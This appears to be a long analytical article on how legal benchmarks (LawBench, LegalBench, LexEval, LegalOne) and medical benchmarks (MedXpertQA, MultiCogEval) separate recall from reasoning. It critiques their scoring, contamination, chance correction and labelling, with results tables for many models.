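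The experiment also had a technical flaw, because the testers shortened prompts longer than 2,048 tokens by cutting from the end, where the article's text is. In the 2024 version, 30 of the 500 prompts with the text were longer than 2,048 characters, compared with 14 of those without it. Some models may therefore have seen only part of the article, or none of it, in up to 6 percent of cases. That could hide a small benefit from the text, but it is unlikely to explain a drop as large as StableBeluga2's.

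Scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The testers had left it at 0.7 for GPT-4 and ChatGPT. When they set it to zero, ChatGPT's score without the article rose from 78.75 to 81.54, four times as much as GPT-4 had lost from seeing the article at 0.7. GPT-4 still did slightly worse with the article at temperature zero (81.53 against 82.64), so its loss may be real but is tiny.

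Legal text helps more when it can settle the question, as a statute often can for an examination question but not for a prison term. *LRAS* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested search on examination questions from JEC-QA. On the hard ones, models without search levelled off at around 35 percent accuracy. Automatically adding retrieved documents to the prompt raised accuracy to 39.0 percent, and letting the model decide what to search for raised it to 49.2 percent.

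LawBench's two sentencing tasks give good evidence that adding the text of the law article didn't improve sentence predictions under the benchmark's conditions. They don't show whether the models already knew the article, failed to apply it, or applied it correctly and then had to guess within the sentencing range it allows.

### Legal training and missing answers

Nine of the 51 models tested in 2023 had extra training on legal material, and none of them ranked in the top six. Fei and colleagues found that this training usually improved on the base model, and they attribute the low rankings to weak base models. Training on more legal text also did not guarantee a higher score. One version of LaWGPT trained on 500,000 court judgments and 300,000 instructions and scored 1.5 overall, while another, built on a different base model and trained on 350,000 legal questions and answers, scored 9.9.

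The level averages can be misleading here too. ChatLaw-13B is a legally trained version of a general model, Ziya-LLaMA-13B. After the legal training, the memorisation average fell slightly, from 22.5 to 21.6, while the application average rose from 14.5 to 41.2. Most of the improvement in application may come from learning to reply with a number. Ziya scored less than 1 on both prison-term tasks, because it often replied with a blank or a meaningless character such as a full stop. ChatLaw scored 76.18 and 73.57 on them, which accounts for about 18.5 of the 26.8 points it gained.

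Fei and colleagues call such cases abstentions: the grading program can't find an answer in the model's reply because the model refused or ignored the requested format. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 abstained on 1.5 percent of items on average and Qwen-1.5-72B on 2.6 percent, compared with 7.7 percent for Fuzi-Mingcha and 7.9 percent for LexiLaw, both legal models. The team suggests that narrow legal training had made these two models worse at following instructions. Other models abstained partly because training with human feedback had taught some of them to decline certain questions.

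Fuzi-Mingcha got 7.8 percent of the knowledge questions right, less than a third of what guessing would achieve. It tended to answer in its own words instead of choosing an option. Some of those answers may have been correct, so the score is a very poor measure of how much law the model knew.

### Fuzi-Mingcha's reading score

Fuzi-Mingcha had the opposite result on reading comprehension, where the model has to answer a question, such as who borrowed the money, from a passage of a court judgment. It scored 97.59, while no other model in the 2023 tests reached 65. The discussion in the 2023 paper attributes this score to topic identification (task 2-4), but the results table lists it under reading comprehension (task 2-5). The table must be right, because Fuzi-Mingcha scored only 18.6 on topic identification.

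Fuzi-Mingcha read legal documents almost perfectly but scored only 8.8 percent on matching a plaintiff's claim to the defendant's opposing argument, a task with five options. Fei and colleagues suspected contamination in 2023. In the 2024 version they found that the model's fine-tuning data included similar tasks, and said it might even have included the test items.

The scoring may have made the effect larger. The reading task rewards answers that closely match the reference wording, so extra words lower the score even if the answer is right. GPT-4 scored lower than Qwen-1.5-72B on this task, which Fei and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's longer answers. A model trained on similar data learns both how to find the answers and how short they should be. That would explain part of Fuzi-Mingcha's lead, though probably not a score of nearly 98.

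Fuzi-Mingcha had the highest overall average of the nine legal models in 2023, at 33.1. Without the reading task, its average falls to 29.7, and ChatLaw-13B and Wisdom-Interrogatory rank above it. Its average on the understanding tasks falls from 30.1 to 22.6.

This case is also unusually easy to spot. Nobody would have noticed if contamination had raised a score from 45 to 60. Most of LawBench's data comes from public sources that any developer could have used for training.

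### Scores from 2026

GPT-4 averaged 52.35 in 2023, and newer models score much higher, even at a far smaller size. Zhou and colleagues report 73.88 for Qwen3-14B, a general model with 14 billion parameters, and 80.10 after they trained it to search for legal information and reason with it. Another legal model of the same size, LegalΔ-14B, reached 80.42.

The two sets of results probably aren't directly comparable, though. Zhou and colleagues give Fuzi-Mingcha 41.22, eight points more than Fei and colleagues did in 2023. They may have used a newer version of the model, different prompts or a different selection of tasks. Any of these could also have raised the other scores, so the gap between 52 and 80 isn't an exact measure of how much the models have improved. But the gap is too large to come only from testing conditions, since Fuzi-Mingcha's score rose much less.

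Overlap between training and test sources is a problem here as well. Zhou and colleagues drew their 2,675 training examples from JEC-QA and two CAIL collections, which also supplied LawBench with its examination questions, its sentencing cases and several other tasks. They therefore describe LawBench as "in-distribution", meaning that it resembles the training material. Even if no test item appeared in training, they had trained their model on the same kinds of question from the same sources.

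They also tested it on DISC-Law-Eval, a benchmark built mainly on legal exams that they had not used in training. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.59 to 75.66, a gain of nine points, compared with six on LawBench. This suggests that the training did more than prepare the model for LawBench's sources. But much of the gain could come from searching for the law, which would improve the model's answers without improving its memory or its ability to apply a rule. A LawBench score from a model with a search engine therefore measures something different from GPT-4's score in 2023, even on the same questions.

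## Other ways to divide legal ability

LawBench's three levels come from education. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) bases its categories on how American lawyers describe their own reasoning, so that lawyers can read the results in familiar terms. Its 162 tasks come from 36 sources and are mostly about American law. Chinese benchmarks released since LawBench divide legal ability in still other ways, and a task classified as application in one can be classified differently in another.

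### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

American lawyers often break legal reasoning into four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Guha and colleagues illustrate the steps with an invented case in which a woman named Amy sues a company, BusinessMart, in federal court. Diversity jurisdiction lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states, so the court needs to know which state BusinessMart belongs to. The company sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida and is headquartered in California, where its chief executive and board work.

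1. **Issue.** The lawyer identifies the legal question. Here the court has already asked it: where is BusinessMart's principal place of business?
2. **Rule.** The lawyer recalls the rule that governs the question. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the principal place of business is where a company's high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities.
3. **Application.** The chief executive and board members are high-level officers in the *Hertz* sense, and they run the company from California.
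4. **Conclusion.** BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

Getting the right answer depends mostly on knowing the rule. Someone who had never heard of *Hertz* might well answer Texas, where the sales are, and thinking harder about the facts wouldn't help.

Lawyers also interpret documents and analyse arguments, which don't fit neatly into the four steps. Guha and colleagues therefore added interpretation and rhetorical understanding, making six types in all. The table shows the number of tasks of each type and the average scores of three leading models from 2023.

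| Type | Tasks | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Does this forum post raise a question about public benefits? | 82.9 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| Rule-recall | 5 | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action? | 59.2 | 46.3 | 57.7 |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Which body of law governs this contract? | 89.9 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| Rule-application: correctness | same 12 | Explain the answer | 82.2 | 58.5 | 61.4 |
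| Rule-application: analysis | same 12 | Explain the answer | 79.7 | 44.2 | 59.0 |
| Interpretation | 118 | Does this clause give a right to audit the other party's books? | 75.2 | 72.6 | 67.4 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Does this sentence from a judgment define a term? | 79.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

Each LegalBench task tests one type of reasoning by itself. A law student who recalls the wrong rule in an exam then applies it, but a model that fails a LegalBench recall task still gets the correct rule in the prompt for a conclusion task. Later benchmarks built from lawyers' work, such as PLawBench and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, test more of the job at once.

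### Grading the explanation as well as the answer

Rule-conclusion and rule-application use the same 12 tasks. In rule-conclusion, a program checks only the outcome. In rule-application, the prompt also asks the model to explain its answer, and a person with legal training grades the explanation using a guide that lists the inferences each item requires.

The grader marks each explanation for correctness and for analysis. An explanation is correct if it has none of five kinds of error: misstating the rule, misstating the facts, asserting the wrong outcome, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. It contains analysis if it draws the relevant inferences from the facts. In one item, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods, or the common law of contracts applies. An answer that chooses the common law "because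 all goods are governed by the common law" is incorrect. One that chooses the UCC but only repeats the rule is correct but contains no analysis, because it doesn't state that a bike is a good.

Conclusion and application need separate scores because a model can reach the right outcome with faulty reasoning. In another item, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can't hear the case under diversity jurisdiction, which requires more than $75,000 to be at stake. GPT-3.5 reached that outcome and cited the low sum, but it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which reverses the rule. It would get the item right on conclusion, but its explanation is incorrect on application.

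GPT-3.5 scored 78.0 for conclusions and 44.2 for analysis, while GPT-4's scores are much closer together. Guha and colleagues found that the models sometimes gave an outcome with no explanation, or just restated the facts and the rule. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differed and the grader marked only 30 items from each of six tasks. The averages for the two application marks also don't show how often an explanation earned both, which for GPT-4 could be anywhere from 62 to 80 percent of the time.

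*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for legal benchmarks in general. It separates the accuracy of the outcome from the soundness of the reasoning and adds a third category, trustworthiness, which includes fairness and safety. Reasoning is the most expensive to test because experts usually have to write grading criteria for each problem.

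### What the type scores hide

GPT-4's lowest score in 2023 was for recalling rules and its highest was for reaching conclusions. It had the same weakness on LawBench, where it made up the text of articles. But the two LegalBench scores are hard to compare, partly because most tasks have a small set of possible answers and the chance of guessing right varies. Guha and colleagues used balanced accuracy for these tasks, which averages the model's accuracy over the $K$ possible answers:

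$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of items whose correct answer is $k$, and $c_k$ is the number of those the model got right. A model that answers "no" to every yes-or-no question scores 50, however rarely "yes" is correct. Twelve of the 17 smaller models scored between 47 and 55 on issue-spotting, so they showed little or no skill at it. One of them gave the same answer to every item on nine tasks.

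Scores also vary a lot within a type. On interpretation, the three large models averaged at least 88 percent at recognising kinds of contract clause, while GPT-4 scored only 47.8 percent on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements. One conclusion task tests hearsay. In the ordinary examples, someone offers an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, and GPT-4 got 97 percent of these right. It got only 45 percent right when the statement served another purpose and so wasn't hearsay. GPT-3.5 got 25 percent of those cases right, and 33 percent of the cases where the "statement" was a gesture. It seems to have relied partly on whether the facts looked like typical hearsay. Each group of hearsay examples contains only 12 to 29 items, so these percentages are rough.

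Current models score much higher. Vals AI, a company that tests models, publishes a leaderboard in *LegalBench* (2026). On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. The top 50 models are within five points of one another, and GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, scores 80.46. Vals AI calls the overall score "largely saturated" and considers the scores by type more useful. The top scores are about 92 percent for issue-spotting and conclusions and 84 percent for rhetorical understanding.

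### What a lawyer has to remember

Rule-recall means something different in American and Chinese benchmarks because the two legal systems have different sources of rules. In a common-law system such as the American one, courts make binding rules when they decide cases. The lawyer in the BusinessMart example has to remember a holding, the case it came from and which courts must follow it. American lawyers use statutes too, but the relevant rule may differ between California and New York. LegalBench's recall tasks therefore include supplying the citation for a legal quotation and saying where a rule appears.

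In a civil-law system such as China's, the main source of rules is a written code, so lawyers need to know articles by number and wording. LawBench's recitation task therefore asks for the text of an article. Word overlap would be a poor way to score a statement of the holding in *Hertz*, since lawyers can word that holding in many ways.

Recall questions can also depend on understanding. One published by Vals AI asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, but one model lost the mark by answering mainly with Rule 5, which covers later papers. The model recalled both rules but interpreted "notice" more broadly than the question writer did, which the wording arguably allows.

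### Three more Chinese schemes

LAiW (Dai et al., 2023) bases its levels on the legal syllogism, in which the major premise is a rule, the minor premise is the facts and the conclusion is the judgment. In Sun's case, the law punishes anyone who illegally enters another person's residence, Sun climbed into Zhang's courtyard, so Sun is guilty. The syllogism has no separate application step, as IRAC does. Whether a courtyard is part of a residence is a legal question, but here the minor premise already includes the answer.

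*LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024) divides legal ability into six categories adapted from Bloom's taxonomy: memorisation, understanding, logic inference, discrimination (judging legal information against criteria), generation and ethics. It has 23 tasks and 14,150 questions, 6,250 of which came from 18 legal experts hired for the purpose. Li and colleagues criticise LawBench and LAiW for reusing datasets that computer scientists designed to test narrow skills, although 11 of LexEval's tasks also come from existing datasets.

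They did fix one of LawBench's problems by making every question outside the generation tasks multiple choice, so five of the six abilities have the same kind of score. They also state that the taxonomy "does not imply a linear learning process". A model can learn tasks from different levels in any order, and one task may draw on several levels.

Recent scores don't follow the order of the list either. *LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 62.3 on memorisation, 85.7 on understanding, 73.6 on logic inference and 41.1 on discrimination. Discrimination covers only two tasks, finding similar cases and proofreading documents, so the low score may reflect those tasks more than judgement in general. *LegalOne* grades generation with a model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, instead of word overlap, and the same model received the highest generation score. It may have written the best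 answers, but it may also have rated its own style more highly.

LexGenius has the most elaborate scheme, with seven dimensions, 11 tasks and 20 abilities. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *LexGenius*, match the dimensions to Bloom's levels as follows:

- remembering and understanding: legal understanding;
- applying: legal application;
- analysing: legal reasoning;
- evaluating: legal ethics, and law and society.

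The other two dimensions, legal language and judicial practice, have no clear counterpart among Bloom's levels. Because the dimensions combine remembering with understanding, their scores can't show whether a model knew a rule but misread it. Liu and colleagues link creating to advanced argument, but all 8,385 questions are multiple choice, so a model never has to write one.

Ten of the 12 models tested had their lowest score on legal application. DeepSeek-R1, the best overall, scored 45.9 on it, compared with 89.1 for six legal professionals. Much stronger models have come out since. On LawBench, by contrast, most models had their highest average on application, helped by generous scoring of prison terms.

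### One task under several headings

Naming the article of law that applies to what Sun did is an application task in LawBench and a logic inference task in LexEval. It could also fit LexEval's discrimination level, which Hu and colleagues describe as judging whether legal information is relevant and applicable in a given context.

LegalBench has no direct equivalent of this task, but under IRAC it would come before application. The facts raise more than one legal question, since Sun also smashed a television and punched Zhang. The model first has to identify those questions, which is issue-spotting, and then recall the article that governs each one, which is rule-recall.

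Benchmarks also categorise other tasks differently. LawBench puts proofreading and summarising under understanding, while LexEval puts proofreading under discrimination and summarising under generation. LegalBench puts two tasks under interpretation although they require applying sections of the American tax code. The headings are useful for finding similar tasks, but a claim that a model is "good at application" means little without a list of the tasks it is based on.

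### Turning the levels into training

Developers now use similar schemes to train models. LegalOne is a family of Chinese legal models from Tsinghua University. After training on legal text and worked answers, the models go through reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores their answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Li and colleagues divide this phase into five stages, each with its own reward:

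1. **Reciting statutes.** The model completes an article from the statute's name or the article number. The reward is word overlap with the real text.
2. **Applying statutes.** The model lists every article that fits a set of facts. The reward is an F-score.
3. **Analysing cases.** The model answers multiple-choice questions with 16 options, so that guessing rarely pays. The reward is accuracy.
4. **Predicting judgments.** A model grader compares the prediction with the court's decision. A prison term earns the reward only if it is within 10 percent of the real one.
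5. **Drafting documents.** A model grader scores the draft against a rubric.

In the second stage, an article counts as found if its overlap score with the correct text is above 0.5. If two articles apply and the model lists three, one of them correct, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the reward is 0.4. The threshold is loose for law, since an article with the wrong prison term can easily pass it. The prison-term reward is much stricter than LawBench's score. For Sun's four-month sentence, only a prediction of four months would earn the reward.

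In *PoliLegalLM*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) began fine-tuning with judgment prediction, which includes finding the applicable law, before moving on to other tasks. They mixed in earlier material so that the model wouldn't forget it, and kept a separate set of 67,913 examples for memorising articles of law. In *SyLeR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models write out the legal syllogism, and reported more accurate answers in Chinese and French. Huang and colleagues object that SyLeR's rewards depend on similarity to a reference answer, and so penalise plausible but legally invalid reasoning too little.

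LegalOne's results don't show that each reward improved the ability it was meant for. The 8-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, by 8 to 15 points on each of the six LexEval abilities. Its average rose from 60.1 to 71.2, close to GPT-5's 71.8. Reinforcement learning added only 2.9 points to that average, and most of the gain came from earlier training. Li and colleagues didn't test the model with individual stages removed.

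There is some evidence that training improved LegalOne more on case questions than on knowledge questions. On JEC-QA, a set of examination questions that LawBench also uses, Qwen3-8B scored 48.4 percent on knowledge questions and 40.8 on case questions. LegalOne scored 63.2 and 61.5, so the gap shrank from almost eight points to less than two. Training on case analysis may have narrowed the gap, but so may the earlier training on court judgments. Part of the improvement may not be specific to law, since the reinforcement learning used only legal material and still raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 65.6 to 73.2 percent.

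## How medical benchmarks separate recall from clinical reasoning

Some researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning in benchmarks such as MedQA and MedMCQA by labelling existing questions as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. These labels follow question length quite closely. Others have tested models on the same medical material in several formats, from exam questions up to diagnosis from hospital records. Scores fall steeply in the higher-level formats, but much of that fall comes from the scoring rules.

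### Labels from GPT-4o

MedXpertQA is a set of 4,460 hard questions, largely from American licensing and specialist board examinations. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each one "reasoning" or "understanding". They used "understanding" for questions that need little or no reasoning and instead test things like medical knowledge or reading an image, so the label means something close to recall. They gave GPT-4o the question, the answer and an expert's explanation, and prompted it to consider how much information the question contained and how many reasoning steps it took.

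Medical experts then reviewed 490 of the text labels and 400 of the labels on questions with images, and found 28 and 11 mistakes. That is an error rate of about 4 percent. (Zuo and colleagues call this a 10 percent sample, but 890 questions are about a fifth of the set.)

The true error rate is probably higher, because a reviewer who checks an existing label tends to let a borderline one stand. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, asked a medical expert to label 100 of the text questions independently, half of them from each group. The expert agreed with GPT-4o on 79. Chance agreement would be about 50, so the labels are better than random, but about a fifth of them are open to dispute.

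Two MedQA questions that Zuo and colleagues print as examples suggest that reasoning is hard to separate from understanding. Their "reasoning" example describes a 3-year-old boy with a barking cough and noisy breathing, and the test-taker must say what a chest X-ray would show. Anyone who remembers that a barking cough suggests croup, and that croup produces a "steeple sign", can answer it. In their "understanding" example, a paediatrician compares 75 infants who had an unexplained episode with 75 who had not, all of the same age, social background and family history. The test-taker must identify matching as the method that controls for confounding. This seems to require applying a concept to a case at least as much as the croup question does.

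Bazoge (2025), in *MediQAl*, used the same approach on 32,603 questions from French medical exams, but with a shorter prompt that left out the answer and explanation. A manual review of 858 labels found 72 clear mistakes (8.4 percent). The labels largely matched whether a question described a patient. Among multiple-choice questions with one right answer, GPT-4o labelled 68 percent of those with a clinical scenario as reasoning, compared with 10 percent of those without one.

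### A classifier trained on the labels

To estimate how much medical benchmarks test reasoning, Thapa and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict MedXpertQA's labels. They then ran it on 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks, and it classified 32.8 percent as reasoning-heavy.

The paper describes the classifier's training labels as expert annotations, but GPT-4o made them, so the classifier learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels. It matched the existing labels on 81 of 100 held-out questions, while a formula that used only the number of words in the question matched 72. Some of this link between length and label is by design, since the labelling prompt instructed GPT-4o to consider the amount of information.

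The classifier's mistakes fit this pattern. One question gives a woman's full history, vital signs and blood results, and asks which test to use to screen a patient like her for kidney disease. The expert called it a knowledge question and the classifier called it reasoning. Their labels were reversed for a very short question about a boy with bleeding gums and bleeding into his joints whose uncles have the same problem.

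The 32.8 percent figure also depends on which benchmarks are included. The table shows the seven largest, with the scores of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on each kind of question.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy (%) | DeepSeek-R1, knowledge-heavy (%) | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning-heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 2,450 | 68.3 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
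| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 1,535 | 11.7 | 83.2 | 89.9 |
| MedQA (English) | 1,273 | 65.4 | 93.2 | 88.7 |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2 | 76.4 | 90.5 |
| Questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 603 | 45.4 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Questions from *The Lancet* | 412 | 31.8 | 79.7 | 84.7 |
| All eleven | 12,609 | 32.8 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

MedMCQA supplies a third of all the questions, and without it the reasoning-heavy share rises to about 45 percent. For MedQA alone the share is about two-thirds, so the classifier's results don't support the view that MedQA's English questions mainly test recall.

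### Comparing like with like

The 11-point gap between DeepSeek-R1's total scores on knowledge and reasoning questions almost disappears within the individual benchmarks, and in four of the seven above the model did better on the reasoning questions. The totals alone seem to support Thapa and colleagues' conclusion that models are worse at reasoning than at knowledge.

The total scores are misleading because the two groups of questions draw on the 11 benchmarks in different proportions. MedXpertQA, by far the hardest of the large benchmarks, supplies 40 percent of the reasoning-heavy questions and only 9 percent of the knowledge-heavy ones. If the knowledge-heavy questions had come from the benchmarks in the same proportions as the reasoning-heavy ones, DeepSeek-R1 would have scored about 65.8 on them, against 64.3 on the reasoning-heavy questions. The gap would have been 1.5 points instead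 of 11.

There may still be a real difference on MedQA, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.5 points lower on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, scored 70.7 percent on the knowledge questions and 60.7 percent on the reasoning-heavy ones when it wrote out its reasoning, but about 52 percent on both when it answered straight away. Writing out the steps therefore added 19 points on the knowledge questions and only 8 on the reasoning-heavy ones. We would expect the opposite if the labels picked out the questions on which reasoning matters most. Perhaps a model this small reasons too badly about long cases for the steps to help much.

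The gaps between understanding and reasoning scores on MedXpertQA are also small. People preparing for licensing examinations correctly answered 45.4 percent of the text questions labelled understanding and 41.7 percent of those labelled reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.4 percent on understanding and 37.9 percent on reasoning. OpenAI's o1 scored 39.7 percent on understanding and 46.2 percent on reasoning, but it was tested on only a tenth of the questions, including about 59 labelled understanding, so chance could easily explain the difference. Zuo and colleagues also removed any question that a model in their screening panel answered correctly on every attempt, which excluded easy questions of both kinds and probably narrowed any gap.

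The French questions give the labels better support, because reasoning models gained more on the questions labelled reasoning. On questions with one right answer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beat GPT-4o by 16 points on those labelled reasoning and by 10 on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, by 5 points and 3 points respectively. Bazoge also reports a smaller average gap between the two kinds of question for reasoning models (2 points against 5.5), but that average is less informative than the comparisons between related models because it includes several small models that ran out of space before answering and scored close to zero on everything.

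The labels are good enough to compare two models on the same benchmark, but they are a poor basis for saying how much worse a model is at reasoning than at recall.

### Rebuilding the same questions at three levels

Another approach is to test the same medical content with different tasks. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called MultiCogEval. Its three levels loosely follow Bloom's taxonomy and the stages of a doctor's training: gaining knowledge in medical school, applying it as an intern, and solving a patient's problem as a resident.

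Take a MedQA question about a 25-year-old man whose shoulder has hurt more and more for three years. The test-taker must pick the enzyme he lacks, which is homogentisic acid oxidase. The model meets this question in four forms:

1. **Original question.** It chooses among five enzymes.
2. **Statement check.** It judges whether the statement "Homogentisic acid oxidase is most likely deficient in this patient" is correct. A twin item makes the same claim about a wrong enzyme.
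3. **Two-step correction.** The prompt says that Alice chose phenylalanine hydroxylase. The model must decide whether she was right and, if not, give the correct answer. In the twin item Alice is right.
4. **Is the right answer here?** The model sees the list and must say whether it contains the right answer. In one version it does, and in the other a new wrong option has taken the right one's place. (Related tests use "none of the others" instead.)

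The original question belongs to the lowest level and the other three forms to the middle one. Zhou and colleagues applied this method to about 800 MedQA questions and 2,816 MedMCQA questions, producing more than 21,000 middle-level items. GPT-4o wrote the statements and the new wrong options. Three doctors checked a batch of 100 and judged about 95 percent of them sound.

For the top level, the team listed the diseases that appear in the exam questions and searched for them in MIMIC-IV, a collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. They kept 2,176 admissions in which the main diagnosis was one of these diseases, covering 42 diseases in all. The model reads the history of the patient's illness and then chooses what to do next: a physical examination, laboratory tests, tests for microbes, or scans. Except for the physical examination, it has to name the specific tests it wants.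 It receives the results from the record and continues until it gives a diagnosis.

The matching is meant to keep a model from failing the top level merely because it has never heard of the diseases. Every disease at the top level appears somewhere in the exam questions, but those questions cover far more than 42 diseases, and the lower-level scores average over all of them.

The levels themselves are also debatable. MultiCogEval puts all of MedQA at the lowest level, "preliminary knowledge grasp", although Thapa and colleagues' classifier labels most of it as reasoning. Some middle-level items also test only recall. For example, the prompt for writing statements includes the false statement "MAP1B is the gene for Dentin mineralization". Judging it takes the same kind of memory as answering the question it came from. The model can no longer pick whichever option looks best, but it still doesn't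 have to apply the fact to a patient.

### Correcting for guessing

Blind guesses succeed more often in some formats than in others, so Zhou and colleagues apply the same chance correction as for MedQA's scores, using each format's own guessing rate. On four-option questions, where guessing gets 25 percent, a score of 79 percent becomes (0.79 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 72 percent. On true-or-false statements, where guessing gets 50 percent, the same score becomes 58 percent.

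The two-step correction needs more care, because there a guesser's score depends on how it guesses. One that always accepts Alice's answer gets every item right in which she was right and none of the others. Zhou and colleagues solve this by weighting the items. With $n$ options, the items in which Alice was right count for $1/n$ of the score and the rest for $(n-1)/n$. If a guesser accepts her answer with probability $p$, and otherwise picks one of the remaining options at random, it scores

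$$\frac{1}{n}\,p + \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-p)\,\frac{1}{n-1} = \frac{1}{n}$$

whatever $p$ is. The corrected score then works as it does for an ordinary multiple-choice question.

The correction accounts for blind guessing but not for partial knowledge. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two gets half of the original questions right, which corrects to 33. It also scores about 33 on the statement checks. When the model is asked whether the right answer is in the list, there is always a wrong option it can't rule out, even if the right one has been removed. If it answers yes whenever an option seems plausible, it scores 0. The model's medical knowledge is the same in each case, so a lower score on a harder format doesn't necessarily mean that the format requires a different kind of thinking.

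### Scores at the three levels

The table gives chance-corrected scores for the two lower levels. The top level has one column for how often the model named the right disease and another for the "full-path" score, Zhou and colleagues' headline result.

| Test-taker | Original questions | Middle level | Top level: right diagnosis | Top level: full-path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 54.4 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 12.2 |
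| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 19.4 |
| o3-mini | 81.3 | 64.5 | not reported | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 65.5 | not reported | 26.5 |
| Four clinicians (apparently not chance-corrected) | 68.8 | 54.2 | not reported | 23.5 |

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the pattern across the levels is now more useful than the scores.

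Most of the drop from the first level to the second comes from one task, which asks whether the right answer is in the list. DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.3 on it, or about 53 percent before the correction for guessing, which is barely better than chance. On the other two second-level tasks it scored 67.4 (two-step corrections) and 53.7 (statement checks), compared with 72.1 on the original questions. Without the low-scoring task, its second-level average would be about 61. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low score to the larger "decision space", presumably because the right answer might now be something outside the list, but a tendency to answer yes would produce the same result. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 45 on this task, which accounts for more than half of its 23-point lead over DeepSeek-V3 at the second level.

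The fall to the top level depends on the full-path score. For each patient $i$, let $d_i$ be the diagnosis in the record, $\hat{d}_i$ the model's diagnosis, $T_i$ the number of examinations in the record and $t_i$ the number of those that the model ordered. Then

$$\text{Full-path score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_i = d_i] \times \frac{t_i}{T_i}$$

The team also averages over diseases, so that common ones don't dominate the score. If the hospital ran 20 examinations and the model ordered six of them before naming the right disease, the model scores 0.3 for that patient. If it ordered all 20 and named the right disease, it would score 1, no matter how many unnecessary tests it added. A wrong diagnosis always scores 0.

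Zhou and colleagues defend this scoring by arguing that missing an important test does more harm than ordering an unneeded one. That is reasonable up to a point, but their prompt tells the model to order examinations "only when necessary for diagnosis", and a model that follows this instruction loses marks. Hospitals also run tests for reasons other than diagnosis, such as checking whether a treatment is working. DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed 53.6 percent of the patients correctly but scored 19.4 because it ordered only about 30 percent of the recorded examinations.

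If we count only correct diagnoses, the second fall mostly disappears. DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 did better at the top level than at the middle one, and GPT-4o did equally well, though Qwen2.5-72B still dropped from 45.0 to 39.6. These diagnosis scores may be inflated, because the instructions to the clinicians suggest that some patient histories already mention the condition, which would make those cases much easier. Even so, a reader who saw only the headline scores would think that these models almost never diagnose a hospital patient correctly, when the best of them did so about half the time.

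### What the clinicians add

To check that the levels differ in difficulty, Zhou and colleagues gave 100 of the items to four licensed clinicians with three to eight years of experience. The clinicians also scored lower at higher levels, and rated the three levels' difficulty at 5.0, 6.0 and 7.5 on a ten-point scale.

The sample has only 20 questions for each of the five tasks. The clinicians' scores also seem to be plain percentages, and a guesser would get roughly 44 percent of the middle-level items right. Correcting for guessing lowers the clinicians' middle-level score from 54.2 percent to about 19, below their top-level score. Their results therefore don't clearly confirm the order of the upper two levels, and the table isn't good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 beat the doctors.

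If scores do fall at the higher levels for both people and models, then those levels are harder, but they may not test a different ability. Multiplying four-digit numbers takes the same skill as multiplying two-digit numbers, even though it is harder.

Two models' scores on MultiCogEval are better evidence for a separate ability. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are within a point of each other on both lower levels, but at the top level DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.5 and o3-mini only 15.1. The top level must therefore measure something that the exam questions miss. This could be skill at working towards a diagnosis, the ability to keep to a required format over a long exchange, or a habit of ordering many tests, which the full-path score rewards.

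### Medical training and the three levels

Zhou and colleagues also compared eight medically fine-tuned models with the general models they started from. Medical training mostly helped at the two lower levels, by up to 15 points. At the top level, only one of the eight beat its starting model, by less than a point. Med42-70B, for example, scored 11 points higher than Llama2-70B on the MedQA questions and 13 points higher on MedMCQA, but its full-path score was lower, at 4.3 compared with 5.2.

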